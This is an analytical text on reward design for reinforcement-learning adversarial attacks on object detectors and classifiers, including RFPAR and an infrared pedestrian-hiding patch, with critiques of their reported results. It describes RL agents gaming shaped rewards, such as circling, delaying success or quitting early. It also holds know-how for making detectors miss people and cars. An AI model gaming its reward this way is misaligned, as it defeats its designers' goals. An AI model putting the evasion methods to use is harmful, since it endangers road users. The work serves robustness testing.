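With a sparse reward, the agent is never rewarded for the wrong outcome, provided that the tester has defined success correctly. *RIPRAG* (2025) trains an agent to write a document that makes a question-answering system return a chosen answer, and part of the agent's reward is sparse. The paper describes this part as the only one that directly measures the attacker's goal, but notes that it gives little signal early in training, when successes are rare.

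REINFORCE learns nothing while every episode has a reward of 0. Subtracting a baseline does not help, because the average of past rewards is also 0. A critic like RIBA's would learn to predict 0 for every perturbation, so its gradient would not guide the policy.

Suppose an untrained agent removes each of three objects with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. It clears the image in one episode out of 1,000 on average, and has a 37% chance of failing in all of its first 1,000 episodes. With ten such objects, it would succeed in one episode out of ten billion on average. In real images, the removals are not independent, since one perturbation can affect several objects, but clearing a crowded image by chance is still very unlikely.

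A reward of 1 for each removed object arrives much sooner. In the three-object example, 27% of episodes remove at least one object. But this reward is still zero when an object's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.51.

### Adding confidence drops

RFPAR's reward pays for both kinds of progress. Let x be the clean image and x′ the perturbed one, fₒ the detector's confidence in object o, and n the number of objects with a confidence above 0.5. Song and colleagues define the reward as

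r = Σₒ [fₒ(x) − fₒ(x′)] + [n(x) − n(x′)].

The first part is the total fall in confidence and the second is the number of removed objects. An invented example shows why both are necessary. A detector finds three objects, and the agent tries two different changes:

| | Confidences | Total fall | Objects removed | Fall plus removals | Reward for clearing the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | | | | |
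| Change A | 0.85, 0.70, 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Change B | 0.55, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

If the reward is only the confidence drop, B earns more than twice as much as A, even though the detector still finds all three objects. With the removal bonus, A earns more. A reward for clearing the whole image gives the agent no reason to choose either.

Whether A is the better change depends on the goal and on whether the agent can continue. If the attack ends here and the tester counts removed objects, A is better. If the agent can continue and has to remove all three objects, B may be the better starting point, because it leaves all of them within 0.05 of the threshold, while A leaves one at 0.85.

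The size of the bonus also matters. In this example, any bonus above 0.42 per object puts A ahead. Song and colleagues use a bonus of 1, which is enough here but not in crowded images. An example that is not from their paper shows this, using an image with ten objects, each detected with a confidence of 0.90. An agent that lowers all ten to just above 0.5 removes nothing but earns almost 4.0. An agent that lowers two of them to zero and leaves the rest alone earns only 3.8, with 1.8 for the fall in confidence and 2 for the removals.

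Dividing the confidence term by the number of objects in the clean image solves this. Each confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the average drop in confidence can differ by at most 1 between any two outcomes, and removing one more object always offsets that difference. In the ten-object example, the two rewards become 0.4 and 2.18.

To compute the confidence term, a tester also has to decide which box in the perturbed image corresponds to object o, which the formula doesn't specify. The detector returns a new list of boxes for every image, and their order can change, so matching by class and overlap is more reliable than matching by position in the list. If no box matches, the tester has to choose a value for the missing confidence. Many detectors return only boxes above a minimum score, such as 0.25. If the tester enters 0 for a missing box, a drop in the score from 0.26 to 0.24 adds 0.26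 to the reward, so the reward jumps at the minimum score as well as at the 0.5 threshold.

### Rewards that use logarithms

RIBA and the agents of Domico and colleagues attack classifiers, and their rewards use the logarithm of the classifier's probabilities. The table compares these rewards with RFPAR's. Here p(x) is the probability of the true class y, Cₖ(x) is the probability of another class k, x₀ is the clean image, and xₜ is the image after t steps.

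| Attack | Reward for one step | Reference point | How success enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFPAR | Σₒ [fₒ(x) − fₒ(x′)] + [n(x) − n(x′)] | Clean image | Bonus for each removed object |
| RIBA | max over k ≠ y of log Cₖ(x′) − log p(x′) | None | Reward turns positive |
| RL Max Loss | log p(xₜ) − log p(xₜ₊₁) | Previous image | Only by ending the episode |
| RL Min Norm | The same, plus a term for distortion | Previous image | Only by ending the episode |

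RIBA's reward is a log margin: the log probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the true class. The reward is negative while the classifier is right and positive once the classifier is wrong, so it needs no separate bonus for success. Krone and colleagues adapted it from the loss function of ZOO, an earlier black-box attack. They removed a parameter that controlled how confident the wrong answer had to be, which would have had no effect because RIBA stops at the first wrong answer.

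Krone and colleagues use the logarithm to emphasise small changes in the classifier's output, which reduces the number of queries the agent needs. Suppose a perturbation lowers the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.98 and raises its strongest rival's from 0.005 to 0.015. The difference between the two probabilities narrows by only 0.02, but the log margin rises by 1.11, from −5.29 to −4.18, almost entirely because the rival's probability has tripled.

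The reward in RL Max Loss uses only the true class, so the same perturbation would earn just 0.01. The reward is logarithmic, so a given drop in the true class's probability earns little while the classifier is confident and more once that probability is low. A drop from 0.11 to 0.10, for example, earns about 0.10. The agent therefore gets a weak signal at the start of an attack on a confident model.

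The two rewards can also rank outcomes differently. Suppose the true class starts with a probability of 0.90. One perturbation lowers it to 0.30 and gives seven other classes 0.10 each, so the classifier is still right. Another lowers it only to 0.45 but raises a single wrong class to 0.50, so the classifier is wrong. The log probability falls by 1.10 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the failed attack gets the larger reward. The log margin is higher for the successful attack, at +0.11 compared with −1.10.

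In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Domico and colleagues rewarded the agent for the decrease in a margin, defined as the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable other class, with a minimum of 0. The margin reaches 0 exactly when the classifier is no longer correct, so without discounting, a successful attack always received more total reward than a failed one on the same image. The revised version, from November 2025, uses the change in log confidence instead.

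A similar margin could work for detectors, although Krone and colleagues do not propose one. When the goal is to make objects vanish, the confidence threshold can replace the rival class. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward would be log 0.5 minus the log of the highest remaining confidence, so it would turn positive when the last object drops below the threshold. Change A would score −0.53 and change B −0.10. This reward suits an attack that has to make every object vanish, but it does not reward progress on any object except the one detected with the highest confidence.

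### Charging for distortion and queries

A tester who wants small perturbations can subtract a penalty for distortion from the reward. In RL Min Norm, a weight c sets how much distortion counts relative to confidence. With the weight on the distortion term, the reward is

r = [log p(xₜ) − log p(xₜ₊₁)] + c [‖xₜ − x₀‖₂ − ‖xₜ₊₁ − x₀‖₂].

The second bracket is negative when a step increases the L2 distance from the clean image.

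The position of c varies between the paper's formulas. In the March 2025 version, c multiplies the fall in confidence, both in the reward and in the program's rule for keeping a change. In the November 2025 version, c multiplies the distortion in the rule, but in the printed reward it still multiplies the confidence term.

The difference is large because Domico and colleagues tested values of c between 0.001 and 0.1. For example, a step might lower the confidence in the true class from 0.80 to 0.72 and change five new colour values by 0.05 each. The log confidence then falls by 0.105, and the distortion rises by 0.112. With c = 0.1, the step scores +0.094 if c multiplies the distortion and −0.101 if it multiplies the fall in log confidence. A program that implemented both formulas as printed would keep this change and then give the agent a negative reward for it.

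The experiment by Domico and colleagues indicates that c weights the distortion term. They found that success and distortion both fell as c increased, and they explain that the agent then values low distortion more. They also write the reward with c on the distortion term when describing the experiment, although the same section first introduces c as the weight on reducing confidence. A reproduction of the attack should put c on the distortion in both places and check that a larger c makes the perturbations smaller.

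None of these rewards directly penalizes queries. A tester can add a constant penalty for each step, but the total has to stay in proportion to the reward for success. At 0.01 per query, an attack that takes 300 queries accumulates a penalty of 3, which outweighs a success reward of 1. This does no harm if every failed episode runs to the step limit, because failure then brings an even larger penalty. But if the agent can end an episode early, for instance by exceeding a distortion limit, it receives a higher total reward by failing quickly than by succeeding slowly.

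### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

With all these additions, the agent may learn something other than how to attack successfully. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a well-known failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

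The same can happen in an attack. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever an object disappears, with no penalty when it returns. An agent that can undo its changes, like RLAB's, could get the reward repeatedly by removing and restoring one object.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which additions avoid such problems. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward of each step from state s to state s′ the amount

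F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Under the theorem, adding the reward does not change which policies are optimal if episodes end in a way that meets a suitable condition.

#### The proof for finite episodes

Take an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every other term except the first and the last, which leaves

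γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of the final state is 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't influence that state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. The sum is the same for every episode from that starting state, so the argument also holds when the policy or the environment is random.

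Klassen gives another proof, which starts from Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q and rearranging shows that the optimal value with shaping is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The same relation holds for every policy, so potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

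*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and explains how it applies to loops. Individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but the discounted sum always reduces to the same terms for the first and last state, so an agent can't raise its return by going around again. The paper also restates the converse, that if nothing is known about the task, then apart from rescaling the original reward, only additions of this form are certain to preserve the best policy.

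#### The potential at the end of an episode

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. But with shaping, the reward is 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the first is higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

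The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in the state where an episode stops, even if it stops at a step limit. The same image can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode. Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the shaping reward on the last step, but points out that this does not solve the problem. The sum of the shaping rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on the agent's actions.

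A constant query penalty illustrates the condition. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per step is the same as shaping with a potential of 1 in every state, because 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. If the potential drops to 0 at the end, the last step's penalty is 1 instead of 0.01, and the discounted total is 1 for every episode, regardless of its length. The agent then has no additional reason to finish quickly. An ordinary query penalty omits the larger final penalty, so it violates the condition and changes the best policy, as the tester intends.

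#### Choosing a potential

Ng and colleagues describe how to construct potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. In an attack on a detector, the remaining confidence can serve as a distance and each removed object as a subgoal. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, which is the return the best policy would collect from that state onward. A good potential for an attack should therefore estimate how close the current image is to success, and changes A and B differ in that closeness.

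Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q estimates. The potential therefore works like a first guess about which states are promising. Experience can correct a bad guess, but it may take a long time.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows how a valid potential can mislead an agent early in training. In its navigation task, the agent must reach a goal and avoid lava, and the potential is the negative distance to the goal divided by the greatest possible distance. At half that distance, a step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12. A step into the lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0 and the agent earns 0.5. The discounted sum of the shaping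 rewards over the whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes. But until the agent has learned this, the larger immediate reward can steer it into the lava.

An attack that ends when the perturbation exceeds its limit has the same problem. Suppose the three objects start with a total confidence of 2.30, and the total has fallen to 1.50 when the agent breaks the limit. The shaping reward for the last step is +1.50 if the potential is minus the remaining confidence, and −0.80 if the potential is the fall so far. The two potentials differ only by a constant and lead to the same best policy, but the second doesn't reward the agent for a failed ending. But it also subtracts the fall so far when the attack succeeds, so the reward for success has to be large enough to keep the last step attractive.

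### What step-by-step drops add up to

Many-step attacks often pay the agent for the fall in confidence at each step, which looks like potential-based shaping. A short derivation, independent of any of the attack papers, shows the difference. Let C(s) be the detector's total confidence in the objects it found in the clean image, and let each step pay C(sₜ) − C(sₜ₊₁). With γ = 1, the return is

[C(s₀) − C(s₁)] + [C(s₁) − C(s₂)] + … + [C(s_T₋₁) − C(s_T)] = C(s₀) − C(s_T).

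The return equals the total fall in confidence. It is larger for change B than for change A, regardless of the route the agent takes to either.

Rewarding each step's drop in confidence is shaping with Φ = −C, except that the final potential is not 0 unless the attack has removed all confidence. If the designer sets it to 0, as the theorem requires, the rewards add up to C(s₀) for every policy, and the agent has nothing to learn without a separate reward for success. If the designer leaves it unchanged, an agent trained on these rewards alone learns to maximise the total drop in confidence rather than to make the attack succeed. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the rewards only speed up learning.

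Adding a reward for success helps, but it has to be large enough to rank every success above every failure. Suppose success means bringing the confidence of all n objects below the threshold τ, and the step rewards have no terminal correction. The success with the lowest total step reward leaves every object just below τ. The failure with the highest total erases all objects but one and leaves the last just above τ. Total confidence falls by (n − 1)τ more in the failure, so the success reward has to exceed this amount. With a threshold of 0.5, that is 1 for three objects and 4.5 for ten.

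With the terminal correction, any positive success reward will do. Let the potential be minus the sum of the amounts by which the objects exceed 0.5. It starts at −0.80 in the three-object example and is 0 as soon as the attack has cleared the image. With γ = 0.99, two episodes of two steps could look like this:

| Episode | First shaping reward | Second shaping reward | Discounted sum | Success reward |
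|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A, then success | 0.99 × (−0.55) + 0.80 = 0.256 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Change B, then step limit | 0.99 × (−0.08) + 0.80 = 0.721 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0 |

Change B earns far more at first, so the agent may try it often early in training. Over the whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount for both changes, so the success reward determines which one earns more in total.

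Potential-based shaping does not help an agent with one-step episodes choose between perturbations. The final state, whose potential has to be 0, comes directly after the first, so the shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) for every action. RFPAR and RIBA use one-step episodes, so any progress term in their rewards changes the objective. This matters little for RIBA, because its reward is positive only when the classifier is wrong. If a successful perturbation exists, the one with the highest reward is therefore successful. With a reward consisting only of confidence drops, the perturbation with the highest reward may fail even when a successful one exists.

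### The order of the changes

Song and colleagues first tried an agent that changes one pixel per step, then abandoned it for one-step episodes. They report large oscillations in the objective and attribute them to the order of the changes. The same pixels produce the same final image in any order, but the return varies with the order. Even five pixels can be changed in 120 different orders, and Song and colleagues argue that this variation complicates training and increases the number of queries and changed pixels.

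The argument depends on how their many-step reward works. It measures every step against the clean image, so a fall in confidence that comes early counts again at each later step. Suppose two pixels together lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3. In one order the confidence is 0.5 after the first pixel, and in the other it is 0.8. The returns below are worked examples, not results from the paper:

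| Reward at each step | 0.9 → 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.9 → 0.8 → 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall since the clean image, γ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Fall since the previous step, γ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fall since the previous step, γ = 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Potential-based, final potential 0, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Measuring each step against the previous one removes the effect of order when γ is 1. With discounting, order has a small effect because an early fall counts more than a late one. At γ = 0.99, the value that Domico and colleagues use, the returns of the two episodes differ by only 0.003. The effect is larger in long episodes, since a fall that comes 100 steps later counts only 37% as much. Potential-based rewards remove the effect for any γ. A success reward would then add the same amount to both episodes, because both take two steps.

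Song and colleagues' formula also reverses the usual discounting, giving the last reward full weight and reducing the earlier ones. At γ = 0.9, the returns for the two orders would be 0.96 and 0.69. A smaller γ would bring them closer together, because both orders end at the same confidence.

Their objection therefore applies to a particular reward and not to many-step training in general. A reward measured against the clean image is sensitive to order, but its more serious fault is that it can favour delaying a successful attack. An agent that lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 in one step ends the episode and earns 0.6. An agent that lowers it to 0.55, just above the threshold, and keeps it there earns 0.35 per step, or 0.70 after two steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns more generally that bonuses an agent can collect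 at every step may favour long episodes or a late ending. One-time bonuses do not accumulate, but they can still change which sequence of actions earns most.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why one-step episodes should work. If the full set of pixel changes lowers the confidence, then by the intermediate value theorem some image between the clean and final ones has an intermediate confidence. The agent could find that image, continue from there and approach the final image in stages. But the theorem applies to images in which all the pixels have moved part of the way to their new colours. RFPAR sets pixels to their maximum or to zero, so Song and colleagues have to assume that completely changing a single pixel also gives an intermediate confidence. This assumption fails if two pixels lower the confidence only when changed together.

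### How a reward goes wrong

A rising return shows only that the agent is learning to collect more reward. To find out whether the attack is improving, a tester has to record each reward term and compare it with the detector's output.

The fault in change B is that scores fall but stay above the threshold. When this happens, the return rises but the removal rate does not, and a histogram of the final confidences shows a cluster just above 0.5. A removal bonus can move this cluster to just below 0.5, since lowering the score further adds little reward. The removal rate then looks high but drops sharply when the tester recomputes it at a threshold of 0.25.

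A fixed bonus for each object also encourages the agent to remove only easy ones. Under RFPAR's reward, lowering one object's confidence from 0.55 to 0.49 earns 1.06, while lowering another's from 0.90 to 0.55 earns only 0.35. Reporting the removal rate separately for each range of starting confidence shows whether the rate depends strongly on starting confidence, which is a sign of this problem. If nearly all the removed objects started between 0.5 and 0.6, the attack has mostly erased detections that were already uncertain. A tester who cares about the strongest detections can weight the bonus by starting confidence or add a reward for clearing the image.

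Replacement boxes are a problem only with detectors that use NMS. When box B replaces box A in the street photograph, a program that follows only box A records a fall of 0.80, although the detector's confidence in the pedestrian has fallen by only 0.10. The removal term in RFPAR's reward is 0 in this case because the number of boxes has not changed, so a large confidence term with a removal term of 0 is a sign of replacement. The program can prevent this error by using the highest score among all returned boxes that overlap the original box and have the same class.

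If the program counts boxes, an attack that removes a pedestrian but also creates a phantom car leaves the count unchanged, so the agent receives no bonus for the removal. If the program instead matches boxes by class, it counts a car as removed when the detector relabels it as a truck, which is correct for a mislabeling attack but wrong for a vanishing attack. A tester can tell relabeling from vanishing by checking whether a box of any class still covers the object.

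When the distortion penalty is too large, the best policy is to change nothing, because an unchanged image earns 0 and any step whose penalty exceeds its gain from the confidence term earns less. During training, the return then rises from negative values towards 0 while the perturbations shrink and the success rate falls. If the penalty is too small, the perturbations grow until they reach the limit the program enforces. The right penalty weight depends on the scale of the confidence term, so a tester who replaces probabilities with logarithms or sums over more objects has to choose the weight again.

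Episode length reveals two further faults. If episodes get longer as the return rises, the agent is probably collecting reward at every step and delaying success. If episodes get shorter while the success rate falls, it has probably learned to end them early to avoid the query penalty.

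## Attacks built for object detectors and their results

Shi, Yang, Xu, Yu and Huang presented *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Using Reward Shaping* at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2023. In *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) list it among attacks that change the image file rather than the scene in front of the camera, and say it fools a detector with subtler perturbations than two other attacks. Their one-sentence summary doesn't include the detector, norm or success rate, so it doesn't show how well the attack works or how much the shaped reward contributes.

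Three later attacks have detailed results. RFPAR, by Song and colleagues, changes scattered pixels. *Infrared Adversarial Patch Generation Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents RLP, which hides pedestrians from an infrared detector with a patch of grey blocks. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, which chooses the position, texture and size of a coloured patch. All three attacks learn from the detector's confidence scores, so they need score-based access, and each uses a shaped reward for lowering those scores.

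| | RFPAR | RLP | PatchBandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the image | Scattered pixels with extreme colour values | One patch of connected grey blocks | One square coloured patch |
| Learning method | One-step REINFORCE | Deep Q-network with many steps | Bandit for the position, evolution strategy for the texture |
| Training | On the attacked images, with resets | On a separate set of pedestrians | From scratch on each image |
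| Detectors | YOLOv8, DDQ, ATSS, Deformable DETR | YOLOv5 on infrared images | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, YOLOS |
| Criterion for success | Object's confidence no longer above 0.5 | Person's confidence below 0.5 | Confidence in the top class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less |

The criteria for success differ between attacks, so a higher success rate does not mean a stronger attack. If an object's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the attack succeeds under the criteria used for RFPAR and RLP but fails under the one used for PatchBandit.

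### RFPAR: scattered pixels, a memory and resets

RFPAR stands for "Remember and Forget Pixel Attack using Reinforcement Learning". The Remember process trains an agent from a given starting image. The Forget process discards that agent and starts a new one from the best image so far. One round of the attack runs as follows:

1. The agent, a convolutional network, observes the starting image and draws positions and colours for N pixels. The program sets the colour values of these pixels to the maximum or to zero.
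2. The program submits the changed image to the detector and computes the reward, which is the total fall in confidence plus the number of removed objects.
3. If the reward is the highest so far for this image, the memory stores the reward and the changed image.
4. REINFORCE updates the policy, and the agent tries again from the same starting image.
5. The round ends when the reward has stopped rising. The program then resets the agent and the memory, and the stored image becomes the next starting image.

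Song and colleagues define the end of a round by comparing the new reward rₜ with the stored one, r*. The reward has stopped rising if

(rₜ − r*) / r* < 0.05

holds for T trials in a row, with T = 20 for detectors and T = 3 for classifiers. If the stored reward is 1.65, for example, a new reward has to reach about 1.73 to restart the count. The formula fails when the stored reward is zero or negative, which can happen while no change has yet lowered any confidence. With a stored reward of −0.1, even an improvement to +0.2 gives a ratio of −3 and counts as no progress. A tester who reimplements the attack needs a separate rule for this case.

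The number of pixels per round depends on the image size and a rate α:

N = α (H + W) / 2,

where H and W are the height and width in pixels. A typical COCO image of 640 by 480 pixels allows about 6 pixels per round at α = 0.01 and 28 at α = 0.05. This limit applies only to a single round. Each successful round adds its pixels to the earlier ones, so the final perturbation is much larger than N. The attack stops when it succeeds or after 100 rounds.

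### Results at five pixel budgets

Song and colleagues attacked YOLOv8n, the smallest version of YOLOv8, and DDQ, a transformer-based detector, on COCO's 2017 validation set. They measured mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Here "removed" is the removal rate:

| α | YOLOv8 removed | YOLOv8 mAP | YOLOv8 L0 | YOLOv8 queries | DDQ removed | DDQ mAP | DDQ L0 | DDQ queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
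| Clean | – | 0.398 | – | – | – | 0.376 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 65% | 0.218 | 521 | 1,403 | 60% | 0.125 | 391 | 1,450 |
| 0.02 | 70% | 0.187 | 955 | 1,427 | 73% | 0.103 | 787 | 1,690 |
| 0.03 | 75% | 0.151 | 1,459 | 1,374 | 76% | 0.075 | 1,074 | 1,512 |
| 0.04 | 76% | 0.150 | 1,814 | 1,348 | 80% | 0.061 | 1,429 | 1,457 |
| 0.05 | 91% | 0.111 | 2,043 | 1,254 | 83% | 0.054 | 1,780 | 1,528 |

Most of the attack's effect appears at the smallest budget. On YOLOv8, the attack removes 65% of the objects at that budget and 91% with a perturbation four times as large. On DDQ, the first increase in the budget adds 13 percentage points, and each later one adds only three or four. The gains on YOLOv8 are less regular. Raising α from 0.03 to 0.04 adds one percentage point, but the next step adds 15, although L0 rises by only 13%. Song and colleagues report a single average for each setting and no spread across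 repeated runs, so part of this jump may be chance. The 91% is the paper's most prominent detector result, so it is worth repeating that setting with several random seeds before relying on it.

The number of queries hardly changes with the budget because, by a rough calculation, a larger budget mainly adds more pixels in each round and only slightly reduces the number of rounds. Song and colleagues define L0 as the number of non-zero elements in the perturbation, which has three elements per pixel. If every changed pixel counts three times, an L0 of 2,043 corresponds to 681 pixels. At 28 pixels per round, about 24 rounds must have added pixels, compared with about 31 for the smallest budget. At the largest budget, the attack used about 52 queries for each round that added pixels. At least 20 of these brought no gain of 5% or more, because a round ends only after that many queries without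 such a gain. A smaller T would save queries but might end a round before the agent has found a good change.

The calculation also casts doubt on Song and colleagues' claim that the attack altered only 0.02% of the area of COCO images, which they report alongside the removal rate of 91%. In a 640 by 480 image, 681 pixels are 0.22% of the area, about ten times as much. The true share is even higher if some pixels count only once or twice towards L0. The L0 figures are therefore the safer basis for comparing RFPAR with another few-pixel attack.

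Song and colleagues acknowledge that pixels set to the maximum value or to zero can be noticeable. They compare these pixels to hot and dead pixels in a faulty camera sensor, and argue that detectors should withstand such defects. But sensor defects don't appear at the positions that harm the detector most, so RFPAR's removal rate is close to a worst case. A test of ordinary sensor faults would also need randomly placed pixels.

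### Four detectors and two measures of damage

Song and colleagues also attacked ATSS, a convolutional detector, and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based one. With the results at α = 0.05 side by side, the two measures disagree about which detector is most robust:

| Detector | Objects removed | Clean mAP | mAP after the attack | Share of mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 92% | 0.227 | 0.006 | 97% |
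| YOLOv8 | 91% | 0.398 | 0.111 | 72% |
| DDQ | 83% | 0.376 | 0.054 | 86% |
| Deformable DETR | 78% | 0.339 | 0.073 | 78% |

YOLOv8 has the second-highest removal rate but loses the smallest share of its mAP. This may be because the removal rate counts an object as gone once its confidence falls to 0.5 or below, while mAP usually includes boxes with much lower scores. A correct box with a confidence of 0.40, for example, would count as a removal but still contribute to mAP. This explanation is plausible because the reward gives the full removal bonus for pushing an object just below 0.5, but Song and colleagues do not report the final confidences, which would show whether this happened.

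The ATSS results also show that the size of the pixel budget can matter little. At α = 0.01, the attack had already reduced mAP from 0.227 to 0.048. The budget mattered more on Deformable DETR, where the smallest one halved mAP from 0.339 to 0.170 and the largest reduced it to less than half of that.

#### Why removing 94% of objects barely lowered mAP

The gap between the share of objects removed and the drop in mAP is widest on Argoverse, a driving dataset whose images are 1,920 by 1,200 pixels. Song and colleagues attacked YOLOv8 on one randomly chosen video. The attack removed 94% of the detected objects with 1,906 queries on average and changed about 0.10% of the pixels, but mAP fell by only 0.05. On COCO, a similar removal rate lowered mAP by 0.29.

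Song and colleagues attribute this to the uneven number of objects per class, since mAP gives every class the same weight. Suppose 188 of 200 objects in a video are cars, and the other 12 belong to seven other classes. If the AP for cars is 0.40, an attack that removes every car and nothing else lowers it to 0. The attack has removed 94% of the objects, but mAP falls by only 0.40 / 8 = 0.05 because it is the mean over eight classes.

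This invented example shows that the explanation is possible, but the published figures don't confirm it because they omit AP by class and the clean mAP on this video. A fall of 0.05 is small if the clean mAP was 0.40, but it is nearly the whole score if the clean mAP was 0.06. Boxes with scores below 0.5 could also have kept mAP up, as on COCO.

The 94% is also based on only one video. Neighbouring frames mostly show the same cars against the same background, so a hundred frames provide far less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated photographs.

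### What the memory and the resets contribute

To find out which parts of RFPAR matter, Song and colleagues removed the memory, the reset or both. They tested this on six image classifiers, not on detectors. Without the reset, the agent keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. Without the memory, the agent's current reward is used instead of the stored one to decide when a round ends.

The memory raised the success rate considerably, but the reset alone barely changed it. The version with both had the highest success rates. Song and colleagues conclude that the memory lets the agent build effective perturbations and that the reset keeps it from overfitting to one pattern.

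The query counts complicate this conclusion. Song and colleagues describe the query conditions as similar, but the averages over the six classifiers differ widely:

| Version | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Neither memory nor reset | 552 |
| Reset only | 438 |
| Memory only | 755 |
| Memory and reset | 507 |

Memory alone raised the success rate but also used 37% more queries than the version with neither memory nor the reset, so some of its gain may come from the longer search. The evidence for the reset is stronger, because adding it to the memory raised the success rate and reduced the number of queries by a third.

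The result may not carry over to detectors. On classifiers, RFPAR changes about two pixels per round and allows only three trials without progress, compared with up to 28 pixels and 20 trials on COCO. An attack on a detector can also partly succeed, for example by removing two of five objects. A memory might matter even more there, because the agent could otherwise lose that progress.

All four versions also keep the REINFORCE updates, so the test does not show what learning contributes. On COCO, the program trains a new agent for each image and discards it after about 50 trials, which is little training for a convolutional network. Keeping the best of 50 random draws would make some progress without any learning. A tester can separate the two effects by switching off the policy updates, keeping the memory, and comparing the removal rates at the same number of queries.

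Allowing RFPAR more rounds can also raise its success rate. On the classifier ViT-B, raising the limit from 100 to 200 rounds increased the success rate from 64.1% to 83.4% and the average number of queries from 613 to 995. Published RFPAR results are therefore comparable only if they used the same round limit.

### A patch that hides pedestrians in infrared images

RLP builds its perturbation over many steps. The agent moves across a grid of 5 by 5 cells on the pedestrian's body. At each step it goes up, down, left or right and fills the new cell with one of two grey levels, which makes eight possible actions. Earlier cells stay filled, so the patch grows as one connected shape. The episode ends when the detector's confidence in the pedestrian falls to a target value or the agent reaches the step limit.

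Zhou and colleagues set the reward for each step to the fall in confidence since the previous step. The reward is negative if confidence rises, and trying to leave the grid carries a penalty of 1. Confidence can fall by at most 1 in total, so this penalty is at least as large as the total reward the agent can get by lowering confidence.

Rewarding the total fall in confidence can mislead an agent when an image has many objects. RLP avoids this problem because it attacks one pedestrian at a time, so the patch that lowers confidence the most also leaves the lowest confidence.

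The agent is a deep Q-network, like RLAB's. It initially chooses a random action 90% of the time, and this share shrinks towards zero during training. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 877 infrared images with 1,192 people and tested it on 378 others with 618 people. The images come from a thermal camera on a vehicle, and the sample includes only people more than 120 pixels tall, which excludes more distant pedestrians.

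The state is described as the position and grey level of the current block. If the network receives nothing else, it can't tell one pedestrian from another, so once exploration ends it would draw the same pattern on everyone whenever it starts from the same cell. This suits the goal of a general patch, but such an agent would not adapt to the image it attacks. With 25 cells and two grey levels, there are only 50 states, so the network may be more elaborate than the task requires.

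#### Results in digital images

The patch lowered the average precision of a YOLOv5 detector from 95.7% to 45.4%. The attack success rate was 68.3%, meaning the detector's confidence fell below 0.5 for about two thirds of the people it had originally found.

After the attack, the detector found at most about 32% of the people with boxes that scored above 0.5, but its average precision was 45.4%. Average precision can't exceed the highest recall that the detector reaches, so at least 14% of the people must still have had a correct box with a lower score. A system that uses a threshold of 0.25 would probably find some of them.

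Two comparisons indicate that the arrangement of the blocks matters. Zhou and colleagues found that the trained agent's patches worked better and more consistently than random arrangements. When they covered the whole patch area with dark blocks, average precision fell only to 73.9% and the attack succeeded in 33.0% of cases. The agent's pattern succeeded twice as often, even though it leaves some cells uncovered. Part of the effect must therefore come from the pattern's shape, since a patch that worked only by hiding the body would work best when it covered the most.

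Adding more grey levels made little difference. The patch worked least well when its brightness was close to that of the human body in the image, because it then hardly changed the detector's input.

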